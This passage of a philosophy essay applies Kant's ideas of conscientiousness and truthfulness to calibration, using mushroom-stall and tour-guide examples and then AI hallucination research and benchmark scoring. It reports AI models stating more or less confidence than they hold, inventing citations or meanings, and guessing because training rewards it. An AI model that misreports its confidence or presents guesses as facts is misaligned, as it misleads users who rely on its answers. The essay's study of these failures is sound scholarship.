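Abstention can mislead in the same way. If Ruth tells the reader "I don't know", her words are true in Kant's strict sense of "know", because her grounds are not objectively sufficient. But the reader will probably conclude that she has no idea where the atlas is, even though she would bet 9 to 1 that it is in the basement. She should at least tell him that she expects it to be there. As with a flat statement, her words should convey neither more nor less confidence than she has.

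People have their own reasons for false modesty. Owen's hedges protect him from blame, because he never fully commits to an answer that might be wrong. The inner oath wouldn't help him, because it works through the fear of claiming too much, and he already has plenty of that. Imagining a bet would help him more. If he would readily risk $99 to win $1 on the library closing at eight, he can say that it closes at eight instead of saying that he thinks it does.

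The duty of faithful expression therefore counts against Chatbot C, which was 90 per cent confident of its citations but stated 60, as well as against Chatbot B, which overstated its confidence. This assumes that a chatbot has a held confidence to report. C's developer could make it truthful by letting it say 90 per cent, which would mislead the student, or by lowering its held confidence to the 60 per cent that its record supports. Kant's duty would favour the second option only if it also required held confidence to fit the facts.

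## Whether the duty extends from sincerity to calibration

Nora identifies mushrooms at a fair. A hundred visitors each bring her one. Each time, she is 90 per cent sure of the name and says so. An expert later checks the mushrooms and finds that she named sixty correctly.

She states and holds a confidence of 0.9, so her expression is perfectly faithful. Her calibration is poor, because her confidence exceeds her accuracy by 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If each answer had independently had a 0.9 chance of being right, she could have expected about 90 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, and 60 is ten standard deviations below that. Someone who is 90 per cent sure should regard staking 9 coins to win 1 as a fair bet. If she had made that bet on every answer, she would have won 60 coins and lost 360.

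Nora did not lie, but a visitor who learned her record might complain that she should not have been so sure. If her grounds for the sixty right answers were no better than her grounds for the forty wrong ones, the complaint would apply to all hundred. In that case, if overconfidence breaches a duty, she breached it every time she answered, even when she gave a visitor the right name.

### An argument that Nora has breached the duty

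Kant never discusses a record like Nora's, but one can build a case against her from what he says about caution, diligence and error:

1. When Nora tells a visitor what a mushroom is and how sure she is, she does something that could wrong the visitor.
2. Before people do something that could wrong someone, they must examine with all diligence whether it would.
3. Whether Nora's answer wrongs the visitor depends partly on whether she has good enough grounds for being 90 per cent sure.
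4. So Nora must examine those grounds with all diligence.
5. If she had done so, she would not have been 90 per cent sure of answers that were right only 60 per cent of the time.
6. So she did not examine her grounds with all diligence.
7. Formal conscientiousness is the consciousness of having applied this caution, and nobody can be conscious of having applied a caution that they did not apply.
8. So Nora has breached formal conscientiousness.

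Step 7 uses Kant's first description of formal conscientiousness. His second description, which concerns taking care to become aware of what one believes, would not support the argument because Nora knows exactly what she believes and how firmly.

Step 2 comes from Kant's *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone*, where he adds to his demand for diligence that the person must testify for or against himself on whether he has met it. Kant sets this demand against probabilism. But a probabilist could sincerely and accurately report that a respected theologian approves of an action and that he himself thinks the theologian is probably right. Kant would still object, because the man has settled for an opinion that the action he is about to take is right.

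The best evidence that Kant wants more than sincerity is his example of an inquisitor who condemns a heretic to death. Kant grants that the man presumably believed firmly that God permitted the killing. Yet he would rather say that the inquisitor had no conscience at all than that he followed a mistaken one, and he applies this judgment whether the inquisitor merely made a mistake or knowingly did wrong.

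As La Rocca pointed out, the inquisitor lacks good enough grounds. Kant says it is certain that killing someone for his religious faith is wrong, unless God has made known in some extraordinary way that he wills otherwise. The supposed command reached the inquisitor through other people, who also interpreted it. Even if it had seemed to come directly from God, like the command to Abraham to kill his son, the inquisitor could have been mistaken about its source. So he may report exactly how sure he is, as Nora does, and still act unconscientiously, because he is surer than such evidence can justify.

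A few lines later, Kant turns to clergymen who make their congregations profess a historical doctrine as firmly as they believe in God. He says there may be untruthfulness in the people's believing the doctrine, or in their inwardly confessing it, even if the doctrine is true. This could mean that people can be untruthful in how they hold a belief as well as in how they report it. But Kant may be thinking only of how they profess the belief, since he complains that they confess as certain something they do not know with certainty.

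Knappik and Mayr quote Thomas Hill's name for this demand for diligence, a "second-order duty of due care", meaning a duty to scrutinise one's acts diligently in the light of one's other duties. On this account, conscience can find people guilty of judging carelessly, just as it can of breaking a promise. Di Giulio similarly thinks that conscience prompts people beforehand to use every available means of avoiding misjudgement, and afterwards condemns any short cut they took.

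Hill and Di Giulio write about judgements of right and wrong, while Nora's judgements are about mushrooms. But sometimes a person cannot act rightly without getting the facts right. Kant gives the example of a judge in *Logic*, the handbook that his former student compiled. The judge has to know, in the legal sense, that the accused committed the crime. If he only believes it, he is acting without conscience. Whether the accused committed the crime is a question of fact, yet Kant makes the judge's conscience depend on how he settled it. Nora is in a similar position if one of her visitors is going to cook what is in the basket.

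### Error as hasty judgement

The *Logic* gives some support to the assumption in step 5 that a diligent person would not have been so badly overconfident. Kant thinks the understanding would never go wrong if it worked alone. Error arises because the senses influence our judgement without our noticing, so that we mistake a merely subjective ground for an objective one. Nora might feel sure that a mushroom is a parasol because it looks like the picture on her calendar, and mistake that feeling of recognition for a reason.

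Kant holds us responsible for our errors because they come from our own propensity to judge and decide even where our limits leave us unable to. He concludes that no error is absolutely unavoidable, except when we have to make a judgement even at the risk of getting it wrong. Kant's physician with the dying patient is presumably in that position, but Nora is not, because she could have told any visitor that she did not know.

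Nora could also have suspended judgement. In the *Logic*, this means resolving not to let a *provisional* judgement become final. A person judges provisionally when they are aware of having more reasons for a claim than against it, but not enough to decide the matter. Kant recommends suspending judgement in order to look for better reasons, and distinguishes this from the sceptics' practice of suspending it in order never to judge. Nora could still have told her visitors that the mushroom looked more like a parasol than anything else, and that she would want to see the underside before she named it.

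A duty of diligence can apply to Nora's investigation even if she could not help being 90 per cent sure. One might object that nobody can have a duty to control what they cannot control, and Kant partly agrees. He denies that the will acts directly on what we hold true, since otherwise we would all believe whatever we wished were true. But people can decide whether to investigate a question or leave it alone, and so indirectly influence what they come to believe.

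The *Logic* also suggests ways to investigate. People should ask whether their reasons are sufficient. Kant remarks that many are content with persuasion, some reflect and few investigate. People should also compare their judgements with those of others, and treat disagreement as a hint to re-examine how they reached their own, though not as proof that they are wrong. And they should beware of assuming that whatever has turned out as expected a few times always will, a mistake Kant blames for the belief that dreams foretell the future. Nora may have become so confident because she named her first three mushrooms correctly.

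Kant comes closest to the idea of calibration in a remark about experience. He says that suspending judgement is hard, partly because the understanding is so eager to enlarge itself, and that it takes a practised judgement people acquire only late in life. He adds that someone made cautious by often having to take back what he accepted is slower to accept things again. Such a person has in effect used his record of mistakes to correct his confidence, though Kant does not say how far he should correct it, or that he should be right nine times in ten when he is 90 per cent sure.

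### Being mistaken and doing wrong

One weakness of the argument against Nora is that it assumes her answers can wrong her visitors, because material conscientiousness is caution about doing wrong, not about being mistaken. Suppose most of the visitors found their mushrooms on the lawn and only want to know what they are called. If Nora tells one of them that a blewit is a webcap, he goes home with the wrong name but is otherwise no worse off, so perhaps she has not wronged him.

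Kant seems to have thought that such judgements lie outside morality. Di Giulio quotes lectures from the early 1770s in which Kant calls the claim that the moon is probably inhabited a logical probability and mere speculation, because it has no influence on how anyone behaves. He says that only a judgement that bears on our actions is a moral one. Similarly, he says in the *Religion* that people do not have to know whether every possible action is right or wrong. They have to be sure only about the one they propose to perform.

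A defender of the argument could reply that giving an answer is itself an action. That is true, so Nora cannot excuse herself by saying that she was only expressing an opinion about fungi. People who ask someone behind a stall a question usually intend to rely on the answer, and she often cannot tell which of them will cook. The reply works for those visitors, and arguably for any visitor whose plans she does not know. But it also shows that the duty is not one of calibration. Nora is just as overconfident towards the man with the lawn as towards the woman with the frying pan, so a duty of calibration would apply equally to both answers, but the duty of caution is much stricter about the answer to the woman.

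### Diligence without calibration

Step 5 is also false in some cases. Suppose Nora checked each mushroom's gills and stem, smelled it, and compared it with the plates in a field guide that mushroom hunters generally trust. But the printer had mixed up the captions in her copy, so forty of her answers were wrong. She had good reason to be 90 per cent sure each time, and she took as much care as anyone could reasonably expect.

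Kant's remark that we have only ourselves to blame for error seems too harsh here. He could reply that Nora should have suspended judgement, but she had no more reason to do so than anyone who learns something from a reputable book. Kant himself says in the *Logic* that we can accept an empirical truth on testimony with the same certainty as if we had experienced it ourselves. If he is right, people can be diligent, rely on a reputable source, and still have a terrible record because the source was bad.

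People can also be calibrated without being diligent. Suppose Pavel identifies visitors' mushrooms at a fair, and knows from previous years that three in every five baskets contain field mushrooms. He tells every visitor, without looking up from his newspaper, that he is 60 per cent sure they have a field mushroom. He is right 60 per cent of the time, so he is perfectly calibrated. But some visitor may be holding a death cap that he could have recognised at a glance, and by not looking he has breached any meaningful duty of diligence.

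These two cases show that neither diligence nor calibration guarantees the other. But a person's record is still evidence of how diligent they have been, and it matters most when that person can see it. Suppose eight of Nora's first twenty visitors come back to the stall with proof that she gave them the wrong name. At a confidence of 0.9, she should have expected about two mistakes. If she really had a 0.9 chance of being right each time, the probability of eight or more mistakes would be about 1 in 2,400. Even without the calculation, she can see that something is wrong with her or with the book. If she is still 90 per cent sure for each of the next eighty visitors, she cannot use the misprint as an excuse.

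So the argument against Nora succeeds if she had access to her record and ignored it, or if she could easily have found it out and never tried. In either case, her fault is disregarding evidence about her own reliability. The gap of 0.30 shows that she had something to find out, but not whether she could have found it out.

### Certainty or restraint

A further objection is that the rule against acting in doubt requires people only to be certain or to refrain, not to proportion their confidence to anything. Suppose an inquisitor is 99 per cent sure that God has ordered him to kill a particular heretic, and is perfectly calibrated about such matters. In a hundred such cases, he would kill about one person whom God had not told him to kill. Kant would forbid all hundred executions, because each would risk a terrible wrong.

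The same goes for Nora if she advises people on what to eat. If she is well calibrated and 90 per cent sure that each of ten mushrooms is safe, she should expect one of them to make somebody ill. The rule would not let her tell anyone to eat any of the ten. She would have to examine the mushrooms until she had no real doubt left, or tell people not to eat them on her word.

Kant rejected an older, looser standard that philosophers called "moral certainty", meaning a very high probability that is good enough for practical purposes. Di Giulio traces this usage to René Descartes, whose example was a man who has never been to Rome but does not doubt that it is a city in Italy. G. F. Meier, whose textbook Kant used for his logic lectures, defined moral certainty as a degree of probability that is as good as full certainty in ordinary conduct. Kant would not rest the principles of morality on probability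 of this kind. He compared them with mathematics, where he also ruled out mere opinion.

Knappik and Mayr illustrate the mathematical case with someone who accepts that 20 + 20 = 40 only because he has counted various collections of objects and thinks the sum will probably hold for others too. They say that he has not made a mathematical judgement at all. He might be very well calibrated about sums, since the many he checked would come out as he expected, but Kant would still tell him to work out a proof or say nothing.

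This is a strong objection to deriving a duty of calibration from the *Religion*. The rule is stricter than calibration in one respect, since a well-calibrated 99 per cent is not enough, but it may be less strict in another. On Knappik and Mayr's account, people are certain when, as far as they can tell, they have no open doubts. Overconfident people have too few doubts, so the rule restrains them least even though they most need restraint. The demand for diligence partly makes up for this, because it requires them to consider any reasons against the action rather than just wait for a doubt to occur to them.

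One can reply that a rule about actions has to be all or nothing, because the inquisitor either signs the death warrant or does not. But confidence comes in degrees, and Kant allows for degrees when he writes about assent, where he has a notion of provisional judgement. Chignell quotes lectures from the 1770s in which a claim is probable if the grounds for it outweigh the grounds for its opposite, and improbable if they are weaker. In the *Religion*, Kant recommends a middle course on doctrines that people could know only through revelation and that do not contradict morality. People should not profess such doctrines as certain, but they have just as little right to reject them as false.

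He contrasts this with the policy of believing too much rather than too little. Its followers reason that if a doctrine is true, they gain by professing it, and if it is false, they have only burdened themselves unnecessarily. Kant replies that they overlook the dishonesty of declaring something certain before God when they know that nobody could assert it unconditionally. By professing as certain a doctrine they know is uncertain, they breach the duty of faithful expression, whether or not there is also a duty of calibration. Kant's ideas could have supported a rule that confidence should match the balance of the evidence, but in these passages he asks only that people not treat an uncertain claim as settled.

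### Belief that goes beyond the evidence

Kant also approves of some firm convictions that evidence does not support, such as moral Belief in God. Strictly speaking, calibration does not apply to this Belief, because there are no similar cases in which to count how often the believer is right. A duty of calibration could cover it only by requiring the believer to be no surer than the evidence warrants. Kant's believer would breach that duty, but Kant thinks the believer does nothing wrong.

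According to Chignell, Kant requires everyone to report truthfully what they hold true, but does not require ordinary believers to be able to say what their Belief rests on. Kant thought that nature cannot have favoured philosophers over everybody else on matters that concern all human beings. If the duty that binds everyone is only to report one's assent, the defender of calibration has to explain why Nora owes her visitors more than a believer owes God.

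Kant confines moral Belief to questions that evidence cannot settle, and in the *Logic* he says that matters of Belief are not objects of empirical cognition. Evidence can settle a mushroom's species. Nora can look at the mushroom, and she has no moral need to think it is a parasol. Kant's point about nature's fairness does not protect her either, since nobody has to run a mushroom stall to live a decent life.

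Merchants are a harder case, because a business deal is an ordinary empirical matter. Kant says that a merchant who enters into a deal needs more than a mere opinion that he will profit. He must believe that his opinion is good enough to justify the venture. This doesn't require him to be surer of a profit than the market warrants. He could firmly believe that the venture is justified while thinking that he has only a 60 per cent chance of making money, if the possible profit is large enough. Kant's approval of Belief therefore rules out a duty to match one's confidence to the evidence on every subject, but it does not excuse Nora.

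### Negligence

Chignell remarks that a sincere but badly grounded belief is closer to negligence than to sin. This fits Nora's fault, if she has one, provided that she can say the cap was brown and scaly but does not realise how many other species look like that.

The remark only distinguishes negligence, which is taking too little care over what to think, from lying, which is misreporting what one thinks. It does not imply that Nora did nothing seriously wrong, since negligence can be very serious when someone's health depends on the answer. Chignell also cites a lecture in which Kant says that persuasion is always blameworthy, and he suggests in a footnote that an innocent mistake may then not count as persuasion in Kant's strict sense. On that reading, Kant can blame the Nora who glanced at each basket without blaming the Nora with the misprinted guide.

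| Person | What they did | Calibrated? | Truthful? | Diligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, in a hurry | Glanced at each mushroom and felt 90% sure | No | Yes | No |
| Nora, with the misprinted guide | Examined each mushroom and was 90% sure | No | Yes | Yes, until complaints reached her |
| Pavel | Gave every visitor the same answer without looking | Yes | Yes | No |

If formal conscientiousness is only truthfulness, as the 1791 essay mostly suggests, all three have met it. If it also includes caution about the matter at hand, as Di Giulio thinks, Pavel and the hurried Nora have breached it, at least towards visitors they put at risk. The verdicts do not track the calibration column on either reading.

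Kant's last published statement on the subject supports the same conclusion. In the passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that Di Giulio quotes, he says that if someone is aware of having followed his conscience, nothing more can be required of him as far as guilt or innocence is concerned. But he adds that people also have to enlighten their understanding about what is and is not their duty. He therefore treats improving one's judgement as a further task, distinct from following one's conscience. One could extend the idea from duties to facts and say that Nora ought to learn more about mushrooms and about how often she is wrong. That would be a duty to work towards being calibrated, which she could fulfil before she is calibrated.

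### What developers ask of their models

AI developers have had to decide whether to write calibration into their rules. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave.

Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. It wants Claude to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", which concerns how confident Claude is, and to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", which concerns whether Claude expresses that confidence faithfully. Nora would meet the second requirement and fail the first. Anthropic joins the two because it holds that honesty partly consists in "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself", so it counts some of what Kant would call diligence as honesty. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's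 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a "formal framework for model behavior". Guo and Wolfe (2026) say in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that it covers "default behaviors around honesty, factuality, personality, style, and much more", listing honesty and factuality separately, as Kant might have done. The first version, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" among its defaults, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That phrase alone calls for a model to report its uncertainty but doesn't specify how uncertain it should be.

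Developers are in a better position than Nora was at her stall, because they can test a chatbot on a hundred questions before anyone relies on it. Chatbot C's developer therefore has a reason to lower its held confidence rather than let it say 90 per cent. A developer who saw the test results and still let it say 90 per cent would be acting as Nora does if she ignores her first twenty visitors. The people who have seen those results owe the student a duty of due care, whether or not the chatbot itself can have duties.

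## Whether confident confabulation is a lie, negligence or honest error

When a chatbot invents a journal article, its answer is false, but that alone does not show what kind of fault it is, or whether it is a fault at all. Kant would judge a human speaker by the speaker's state of mind, and people can give the same made-up answer in quite different states of mind.

### Four guides and a clock tower

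A visitor asks a tour guide for the date of a clock tower, and the guide flatly answers "1640". The true date is 1712.

If the guide knows this and says 1640 because visitors tip better for older buildings, he is lying by any definition Kant gave. The nearest equivalent in a chatbot is an answer that conflicts with information the system has. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested language models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models invented a meaning 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what such a thing meant, but answered wrongly only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed. If both figures cover the same items, then for at least 17.2 per cent of them a model explained something whose existence it did not accept when asked directly.

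These explanations may not be lies like the guide's. Asking what a term means presupposes that it means something, and the model may not have used its contrary information when it answered. A guide who would have remembered 1712 if someone had asked "are you sure?" is careless, but he isn't lying as the first guide is. Some of the denials may also reflect general caution, since models that often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often when asked about real ones.

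A second guide knows he has no idea how old the tower is, but says "1640" because a date sounds better than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that looks similar. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of their number, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such scattered answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Kant would call the second guide a liar as well, because the guide knows he is guessing but speaks as if he were not. He would have been truthful if he had presented the date as a guess.

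A third guide knows no more than the second but feels no doubt. Half the buildings on his route date from the 1640s, and "1640" comes to him as easily as the dates he has learned. A chatbot in this position would name the same non-existent article every time and, if asked, put its chance of being wrong near zero. Kant's verdict depends on whether the guide looked into himself before he spoke. If he did, and found that he was sure, he is truthful but persuaded, and Kant would blame him for judging hastily. If he didn't, he is like the man who says "I believe" without looking into himself, whom Kant calls a liar.

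The fourth guide learned the date from the town's official guidebook, which contains a misprint. He has made an honest error, and Kant could blame him only if the occasion called for a check that he failed to make. Chatbots similarly pick up falsehoods from their training text. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3 would repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The system is repeating a claim rather than making one up, so this is not strictly confabulation, but a user who sees only the answer can't tell the difference.

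### Whose knowledge the answer departs from

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, separate the fourth case from the other three. They take their idea of honesty from Confucius, who said that wisdom is saying you know when you know and saying you don't when you don't. They distinguish *world knowledge*, or generally accepted facts, from *model knowledge*, or whatever a particular model has learned. If a developer trained a model on text in which Abraham Lincoln was the first US president, its model knowledge would include that falsehood.

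They call any output that conflicts with world knowledge a hallucination. A hallucination is *faithful* if it matches what the model has learned and *unfaithful* if it does not, including when the model has learned nothing relevant. They define lying more narrowly, as deliberately departing from one's knowledge to achieve some goal. The model with the Lincoln error is candid when it repeats the error, and they think the only ways to correct it are to give it an outside source or to edit what it has learned.

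The distinction fits Kant's contrast between untruth and untruthfulness, but "unfaithful" covers the first three guides, whom Kant would not judge alike. The third guide is not misreporting anything if he looked into himself and found that he was sure. Yang and colleagues also can't easily tell whether a particular wrong answer is faithful. They assume that when a commonly used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is probably making something up, and they set lying aside because models at the time rarely lied without special prompting. Both assumptions were reasonable for trivia questions but are less safe when prompts pressure the model, as those of Ren and colleagues do.

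Evans and colleagues' concept of "negligent falsehoods" avoids the problem of finding out what the model knows. A falsehood is negligent if AI systems of the time could have recognised that it was too likely to be false. Courts similarly ask what a reasonably careful driver would have done, so a driver's failure to notice a red light is no defence.

An experiment with made-up bacteria shows how one might apply the test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names each and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models still assigned the species to a group in 33.6 per cent of 11,399 responses. The rate was only 0.5 per cent for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano and 92 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Since some models could recognise nearly all the names as unknown, the others' answers look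 like negligent falsehoods, whatever was going on inside them. However, Llama 3.2 3B is older and very small, so it may be unfair to compare it with newer models. Evans and colleagues' standard therefore needs a rule about which systems count as comparable.

| What lies behind the answer | Yang and colleagues | Kant on a human speaker | Negligent falsehood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary information | Unfaithful, and a lie if deliberate | A lie, if he is aware of the information | Yes |
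| No information, low confidence | Unfaithful | A lie about how sure he is | Yes |
| No information, no doubt | Unfaithful | Hasty judgement if he looked into himself, a lie if he did not | If comparable systems would have caught it |
| A learned falsehood | Faithful | Honest error, unless he should have checked | If comparable systems would have caught it |

Evans and colleagues also define an AI "lie" without mentioning intention, as a false statement that the system selects strategically for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. A sales chatbot that made false claims because it had learned that they sell vacuum cleaners would be lying in this sense, even if it had no beliefs about vacuum cleaners. The article that the chatbot invented for the student probably would not count, unless the chatbot's training had rewarded answers that pleased users, whether or not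 the answers were true.

### Bullshit

Some philosophers think that training does that, and that neither "lie" nor "error" is the right word for the result. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt contrasted the liar, who must keep track of the truth to hide it, with the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true as long as it makes the right impression. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system has misperceived something, when it produces true and false sentences in the same way. They distinguish *hard* bullshit, in which the speaker tries to mislead people about what he is up to, from *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

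*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) traces the indifference to a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones chosen. DeVilling argues that people tend to choose full, polished answers over admissions of ignorance, so the model learns to sound as if it knows. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a commercial model told a user the time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it apologised and said it should not have given a specific time.

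An obvious objection is that only an agent can bullshit. Frankfurt was describing people, who could care about the truth but don't. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees doesn't care about the temperature either, but we wouldn't call its reading bullshit. If a chatbot has no attitudes, then calling it indifferent to the truth means only that it has no attitude to the truth, and the same goes for the thermometer.

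DeVilling replies that there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". On this view, an assertion is bullshit if the process that produced it rewards assertions for their effect on the audience and not for the evidence behind them, even if nobody has any attitude towards the truth. This makes the word usable for machines, but it gives up what made the word interesting, which is that we blame the speaker when we use it, as when we call a politician's speech bullshit. If the indifference lies in a training process, we could blame only the people who designed it.

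Frankfurt's bullshitter resembles the man who says "I believe" without looking into himself. Neither needs to think that what he says is false, but both speak as if they had checked when they haven't, often to win approval, as Job's friends did. Kant also feared that careless professions of belief would corrupt a whole community's way of thinking, much as Frankfurt considered bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lies.

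But the bullshitter fails to check the facts, whereas the man in Kant's example fails to check his own mind. A politician may know that he has no view about the figures he is quoting. A devout parishioner may care whether there is a life after death, yet recite that there is one without ever asking himself whether he believes it. Kant's remedy for the parishioner is to look inward, which would do little for the politician, who already knows that he doesn't care. Kant also counts it as a lie to profess a belief without checking that one holds it, while Frankfurt defines bullshit by how it differs from lying.

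DeVilling also describes a model like Chatbot B, which is 70 per cent confident of each of fifty trivia answers, gets 35 of them right, and states all fifty without qualification. Something in the system is sensitive to the truth, but its wording conceals this. "Misreporting how sure it is" seems more informative than "bullshit", because it identifies what is missing from the answers.

### What training rewards

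Kalai and colleagues explain more exactly how guessing arises, starting with *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know".

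Kalai and colleagues prove that when a calibrated model faces questions with many possible wrong answers, its error rate in generating statements is at least about twice its error rate in sorting true statements from false ones. The sorting test uses an equal mix of true and false statements and classifies each by the probability the model assigns to it. Where a pattern exists, as in spelling, sorting is easy and the model rarely errs. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model whose training data doesn't include someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the other 364.

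One can estimate how often this happens by counting the facts that occur only once in the training text. If many birthdays occur just once, the text probably omits many others. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 per cent of birthday facts occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

In this argument, "calibrated" means that the model's probabilities for pieces of text match how often such text occurs, not that its confident claims are usually true. A pretrained model that had no information about someone's birthday might represent this accurately by spreading its probability evenly over the calendar. But if it then generates a date, the sentence looks like any other sentence about a birthday, so its stated confidence is close to certainty even though its held confidence is 1/365.

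Invented citations fit this explanation less well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that published articles are usually mentioned several times, on web pages, on CVs and in other articles' references. They suggest that the model may be at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, the chatbot that failed the student may have been trained on the right article and still been unable to reproduce it.

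Developers can use later training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that the usual ways of scoring models discourage such admissions. They compare models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than leaving a blank whenever *p* is above zero, even at 1/365.

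To discourage guessing, they propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, while a blank still scores zero. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the 2026 version has the correct figure.) A student who is 90 per cent sure gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering. One who is 60 per cent sure loses, since 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so he should leave the question blank. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and leaving it blank both average zero. The same arithmetic applies to Ruth's bets on the atlas.

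They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. The 2026 paper shows how much this can matter, using two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column applies the penalty of 3 to the published percentages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
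|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −46.4 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore does not show that it was less able to answer the questions, since it had declined some that it could have got right by guessing.

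This mechanism is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are indifferent to the truth. An accuracy score rewards only true answers. Training to maximise it would favour true answers over false ones wherever the model could tell them apart, but it wouldn't favour a blank over a false answer. The model is then more like a student guessing in an exam, who hopes to be right, than Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether he is. Both pressures may be at work, since people's preferences can reward an impressive tone while benchmarks reward lucky guesses.

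### Results from 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so declining to answer does not lower the score. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the October 2026 version, reports a top score of 54, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Easier questions do not explain the improvement, because the company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

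The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered partly or declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11 per cent. The rate alone is a poor guide to how useful a model is, because a model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate.

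The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, got 68 per cent right and had a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong, or roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead by about nine points. With a penalty of 3, it would score close to zero and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45, though either model might have declined more often if the instructions had stated that penalty. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked.

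*KGHaluBench* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison of two older, smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts for 38.8 per cent of the things the researchers asked about. But Llama hallucinated in only 30 per cent of cases, against Gemma's 58.67 per cent, because it declined far more often. By this measure the two models knew about the same amount, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the gap. Refusal also has drawbacks. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined nearly half the questions, and the researchers recommend that a model that declines should at least tell users where to look.

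It is harder to say whether the wrong answers come from systems like the second guide, who ignores his doubt, or like the third, who has none. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They stated the scoring rule in each question, with thresholds of up to 0.9. The models nearly always declined more often as the threshold rose, so they had some signal of doubt and could act on it. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. Either they registered too little doubt or they gave their doubt too little weight. The scores don't show which, though for Kant the first would be hasty judgement and the second untruthfulness.

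### The speaker and the people who set the incentives

A guess in an exam need not be untruthful. If everyone knows that a blank earns nothing, a student who writes "1640" isn't claiming to be sure of it, just as Ruth wasn't claiming to be sure when she told her colleague which floor to search first. A model that guesses on a benchmark doesn't mislead anyone either. But if developers give a model with the same habit to a student who wants a real citation, its guess can mislead her, because she has no reason to think it is a guess.

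Incentives do not usually excuse human speakers. Kant blames those who feign belief under pressure as well as those who apply the pressure. But people like Job's friends could have held to what they believed and accepted the consequences. A chatbot's training forms its habits in the first place, so it differs from a temptation put to a speaker who already has settled habits of honesty. The chatbot is more like the pupils who learned Kant's catechism by heart, and few people would blame a child for reciting what the school had taught.

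The people who train models can also change the habit. Yang and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama 2 model and sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions. They then trained it on its correct answers and on admissions of ignorance in place of its wrong ones. Before this training, it never declined a question. Afterwards, by their measure, it declined 67.7 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, but also 15.9 per cent of those it had previously got right. When the original model was simply told that it could decline, the first figure was 33.8 per cent.

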